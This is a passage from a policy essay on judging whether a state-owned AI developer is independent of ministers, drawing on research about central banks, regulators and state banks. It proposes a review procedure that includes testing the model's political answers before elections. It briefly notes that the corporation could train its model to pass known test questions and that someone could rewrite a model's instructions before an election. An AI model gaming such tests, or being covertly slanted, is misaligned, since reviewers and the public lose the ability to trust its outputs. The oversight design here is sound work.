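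Clause 6 belongs in the constitution if the country has one that ranks above ordinary law. In other countries its legal force is doubtful, and the founding government should include it only if the opposition agrees and the clause itself wins two-thirds of the vote. An opposition that has voted for the bans will find it awkward to repeal them after taking office, even if no court would stop it.

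## Judging whether the corporation is independent in practice

A government that cannot easily amend the Act can still control the corporation through appointments, money or private pressure. Asking the directors whether this is happening will not settle the question, because a board that gives way to a minister has good reasons to deny it. Researchers have faced the same problem when studying central banks, regulators and state-owned banks, and an outside reviewer can use several of their methods.

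### Scoring the law

Researchers usually measure legal independence by scoring the text of the statute. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 on 16 criteria, each from 0 to 1, including the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal and who had final authority in a dispute with the government. Limits on lending to the government made up half the total weight. In the 1980s West Germany had the highest score, 0.69, and Poland the lowest, 0.10.

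A score of this kind can depend on small drafting choices. Suppose the responsible minister picks the example corporation's directors from a shortlist. Their six-year terms would score 0.75 and for-cause removal 0.83. Appointment by a minister would score 0, as would the lack of a rule in the Act against directors holding other government posts. The four scores would average about 0.40. Adding one sentence to the Act to ban such posts would raise the average to about 0.65, even if no director had ever wanted one.

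Researchers also disagree about which clauses to count. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop studied 175 regulators and found that some commonly used items did not fit with the others.

### Counting departures

The law can also be a poor guide to how independent an institution is in practice. Argentina's central bank governors had a legal term of four years, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government, or even the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989, they served about a year on average.

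Cukierman and colleagues therefore also measured turnover, the average number of times the governor changed each year. They reasoned that a governor who usually leaves before the government does is easier to influence. Since most governments face an election after four years or more, they set the threshold for concern at 0.2 to 0.25 changes a year, or an average stay of four to five years.

Legal independence and the turnover of central bank governors were almost unrelated. In the 1980s Turkey's central bank law scored 0.46 for independence, close to the American score of 0.48, but Turkey changed governors four times as often and its inflation was many times higher.

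In industrial countries, stronger laws went with lower inflation. Raising a law's score from 0.2 to 0.6 was associated with a fall of about 2.4 percentage points in the share of its value that money lost each year. The limits on lending accounted for this result, and the rules on appointments, policy-making and objectives added nothing detectable. In developing countries the law made no measurable difference, but a rise in turnover from 0.2 to 0.4 changes a year was associated with an increase of about 5.6 percentage points in the share of value lost.

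Some of that link is reverse causation, because governors also lose their jobs when inflation is high. A chief executive of an AI developer might likewise leave because an expensive training run had failed, without any political pressure.

The result on lending limits is encouraging for drafters in countries where the government obeys the law, because a lending limit, much like the release gate, is a fixed rule that outsiders can check. The comparison is loose, though, since a loan is far easier to measure than the danger of a model.

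### Does a stronger law help regulators?

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, collected data on the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. Chief executive turnover averaged 0.19 a year. They combined this with a measure they call vulnerability, the percentage of changes of government that led to a new chief executive within six months. Vulnerability averaged 9 per cent.

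Hanretty and Koop found a link between legal and actual independence only after adjusting for other differences between countries, mainly the strength of the rule of law and the number of parties or institutions whose agreement a government needs before it can act. The unadjusted correlation was 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match. After the adjustment, an increase of one standard deviation in legal independence (a typical difference between regulators) raised actual independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The same step in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect.

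Even the modest effect of legal independence is somewhat fragile. It lost statistical significance when departures were counted within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six.

In their Greek example, a new government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator after the 2004 election. To make that regulator as independent as its German counterpart, Greece would have had to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator one of the strongest statutes in the sample. A better Act is worth having, but a drafter should expect much less from it where ministers often ignore the law.

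### Choosing a friendly governor

Central banks' legal independence has kept rising since these studies, even after the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Romelli (2024) found this in *Trends in central bank independence* by scoring the laws of 155 countries up to 2023.

*(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues, 2024) used biographies, press coverage and expert opinion to judge why governments chose particular central bank governors. It found that the choices had become more political, especially after major reforms meant to keep politics out. One likely explanation is that a government that can no longer instruct a governor takes more care to pick one who agrees with it. Political appointments were also associated with less independence in practice and worse results on inflation and financial stability.

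The damage done by a political appointment can depend on the appointee's views. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, studied 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies since 2000. Inflation was higher and less stable under political appointees, but long-term inflation expectations rose only when the appointee was also unorthodox. A reviewer of an AI developer should therefore look at what new directors have said about testing and release, as well as their party ties.

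### What state-owned banks do before elections

Turnover shows that a government could have influenced a public body, but not what the body did as a result. Banks provide more direct evidence because they record every loan.

*Politicians and banks* (Dinç, 2005) followed the largest banks in 36 countries, usually ten in each, from 1994 to 2000. It compared how lending changed in election years at state-owned banks and at private banks in the same country. This method controls for permanent differences between the two kinds of bank and for anything that affects both, such as an economic boom.

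In election years, state-owned banks in the 19 emerging markets increased their lending relative to private banks by about 11 per cent of a state-owned bank's loans. More than half of this gap came from private banks, whose loan growth fell by about 3.1 per cent of their assets, while state-owned banks' loan growth rose by about 2.4 per cent. Dinç considered whether private banks were waiting for the election result, but found no rise in their lending the following year.

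He found no election effect in the 17 developed economies, but the study may have missed one. Local governments own many of the state banks there and may care more about local elections, which the study did not cover.

Other research supports the finding for poorer countries. *Bank Ownership and Performance* (Micco, Panizza and Yañez, 2005) found that the performance gap between state-owned and private banks widened in election years. *Elections and economic cycles* (Economic Research Forum, 2020) found that in Turkey, the election cycle in state-owned banks' lending to companies varied with a province's political loyalties.

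Italy is a useful test because it is a rich country where parties openly shared out the top jobs. Until 1993, a committee chose the chairs and senior managers of state-owned banks, and parties held seats on it according to their strength in Parliament. In 1992 the committee filled 131 posts in three meetings.

Sapienza (2004), in *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, examined loans from 85 Italian banks to nearly 7,000 companies between 1991 and 1995. Wherever possible, she compared the rates that state-owned and private banks charged the same company in the same year. After adjusting for differences between the banks, she found that state-owned banks charged 0.44 percentage points less.

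Sapienza concluded that political patronage was the best explanation for the cheap loans. Even companies with plenty of unused private credit got the discount, and large firms got a bigger one than small firms. That pattern fits poorly with a legitimate subsidy for firms that private banks neglect.

Her most direct test of that explanation found a small effect. At 36 state-owned banks where she could identify the chair's party, interest rates were lower where that party was stronger. Rates were 0.09 percentage points lower in the province where the largest party was strongest, with 52 per cent of the vote, than in the province where it was weakest, with 7 per cent. On a loan of 1 million, that is 900 a year, compared with 4,400 for the whole state-bank discount.

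### What carries over to an AI developer

Dinç gives several reasons why banks are easier for politicians to misuse than most state firms, and three apply to AI. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a loan is sound, just as they cannot see why a developer changed its training data. The harm from a bad decision may appear years later. Banks lend to every industry, and a general-purpose model can serve almost any of them.

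The statistical methods are harder to apply to an AI developer. Sapienza needed more than 26,000 observations to detect the effect of party strength. A corporation that released three major models a year would have only 30 releases in a decade, far too few to reveal a slight tendency to time them around elections. AI also has no single measure of success, as central banks have with inflation. The central bank research also does not show that an independent AI developer would be safer, because a board free of ministers could still be reckless.

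The corporation's models do produce one thing in huge numbers, their answers, and Dinç's method would work on those. Suppose a reviewer puts 2,000 questions about the government's record to the corporation's model and another 2,000 to private models. The reviewer does this in an ordinary year and again just before an election:

- Corporation's model: critical answers fall from 40 to 31 per cent, a drop of 9 points.
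- Private models: critical answers fall from 42 to 40 per cent, a drop of 2 points.
- Difference: 9 − 2 = 7 points.

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points. Comparing against the private models' drop accounts for any real improvement in the government's record. The result would not prove that a minister had interfered, since the corporation might have retrained its model for some other reason, but it would help the reviewer decide which changes to investigate. The reviewer should keep the questions secret, or the corporation could train its model to pass.

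### A procedure for the reviewer

The state auditor, or an expert whom the legislature appoints, could review the corporation every two years. The reviewer would need access to board papers, messages with ministers' offices and the records of every change to a released model. The steps could be:

1. List the dates when chief executives, directors and heads of safety testing left, and compare them with changes of government.
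2. Count the months that board seats stood empty and the days when the board had no quorum.
3. List every major change of course and match it with a published ministerial direction or a board paper that explains it.
4. Compare the grant before and after each dispute with the grants of similar public bodies.
5. Count how often a safety finding delayed, changed or stopped a release, and check what happened to the staff who reported it.
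6. Test the models' political answers, as in the example above.

**Vacancies.** A nine-seat board has 216 seat-months over two years. If 54 of them were vacant, an average of a quarter of the seats were empty. Turnover figures would not show this, nor would they show the months in 2025 when the Tennessee Valley Authority had no quorum. Slow background checks can also leave seats empty, so the reviewer should find out how long the minister had the shortlist before choosing.

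**Changes of course.** This step matters most, because ministers in Britain and India put pressure on public corporations without publishing a direction. If the corporation changed course 20 times in two years, and published directions explain two of the changes and board papers another 14, the reviewer should spend most of the available time on the remaining four. A corporation with several published directions may be more independent than one with no published directions but a series of sudden, unexplained reversals.

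Suppose the board refuses a minister's request, and the next year the corporation's grant falls by 12 per cent while similar public bodies lose 4 per cent. For the example corporation, with its grant of 1.2 billion, the extra 8 percentage points come to 96 million. One such cut could be a coincidence, but a cut after every dispute would be hard to explain innocently.

**Safety findings.** Suppose the corporation has applied for 30 release certificates and received them all. If one application in ten deserved to fail, a careful assessor would approve all 30 only about 4 per cent of the time. But the corporation's staff may have dropped dangerous models before applying, so the reviewer should count those decisions too. If test results have never stopped or delayed a release, either the models were unusually safe or the tests had little influence.

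### Four chief executives in ten years

Suppose the example corporation has appointed four new chief executives in ten years. Its turnover rate is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 a year, which means an average stay of two and a half years. This rate is well above the danger level of 0.2 to 0.25. Turkey's central bank also averaged 0.4 between 1950 and 1989, while no industrial country in the study averaged more than 0.2.

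High executive turnover can be a warning sign of political interference, but it does not prove it. If the normal rate were 0.2 changes a year, four or more changes in ten years would happen by chance about 14 per cent of the time. AI executives can also leave for much better-paid jobs.

The timing of the departures provides stronger evidence. Suppose the country changed government three times in the decade, and each time the chief executive left within six months. Those three six-month periods make up 15 per cent of the decade. If the four departures had been randomly timed, the chance of at least three falling in those periods would be about 1 per cent. The corporation's Act lets the board choose the chief executive, and the directors' staggered terms would normally stop a new government from appointing a majority of the board within six months. The reviewer should therefore ask what persuaded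 the existing directors, or the chief executives themselves, to act so quickly.

If one chief executive stayed for the whole ten years, turnover would be zero. That chief executive may have been secure enough to refuse ministers, or may never have tried to refuse them. Cukierman and colleagues thought that obedience probably explained some of the lowest turnover rates, including those in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom.

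Hanretty and Koop were more optimistic about regulators, because the biographies of long-serving heads gave little sign of obedience. Valfrid Paulsson, the longest-serving head in their sample, ran Sweden's environmental regulator and successfully opposed a government plan to dam a river. Low turnover at the corporation is weak evidence of independence without a similar episode, so a reviewer should look for a time when the chief executive refused something a minister badly wanted and kept the job.

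### The OECD checklist

A reviewer can assess the corporation's ordinary governance against the OECD's revised guidelines on state-owned enterprises. The OECD wrote them mainly for commercial enterprises but also considers them useful for non-commercial ones with public policy purposes, "whether or not in a corporate form". In the table below, the first column paraphrases some of their main principles, and the last suggests what to add for an AI developer.

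| Principle | Evidence to look for | Addition for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The government explains why it owns the enterprise | A published policy that ministers follow | Which dangerous abilities the corporation may develop, and why |
| The board runs the enterprise without daily interference | Minutes in which directors reject or change proposals | A record of who altered a model's training or instructions |
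| Ownership is separate from regulation | Different ministers, staff and budgets | Release assessors whom the owner cannot choose or pay |
| The government pays openly for public policy tasks | Written agreements and separate accounts | The value of free computing time and early access to models |
| Directors have suitable skills | Published reasons for each appointment | Directors who can question safety test results |
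| An independent auditor checks the accounts | Full audit reports | An audit of safety tests and the security of model weights |

The guidelines cover state enterprises of every kind, so they set no conditions for releasing a model, no test for political bias in its answers and no rule on who may hold its weights. A financial auditor could approve the corporation's accounts without noticing that someone had rewritten a model's instructions a month before an election, because the change would have cost almost nothing.
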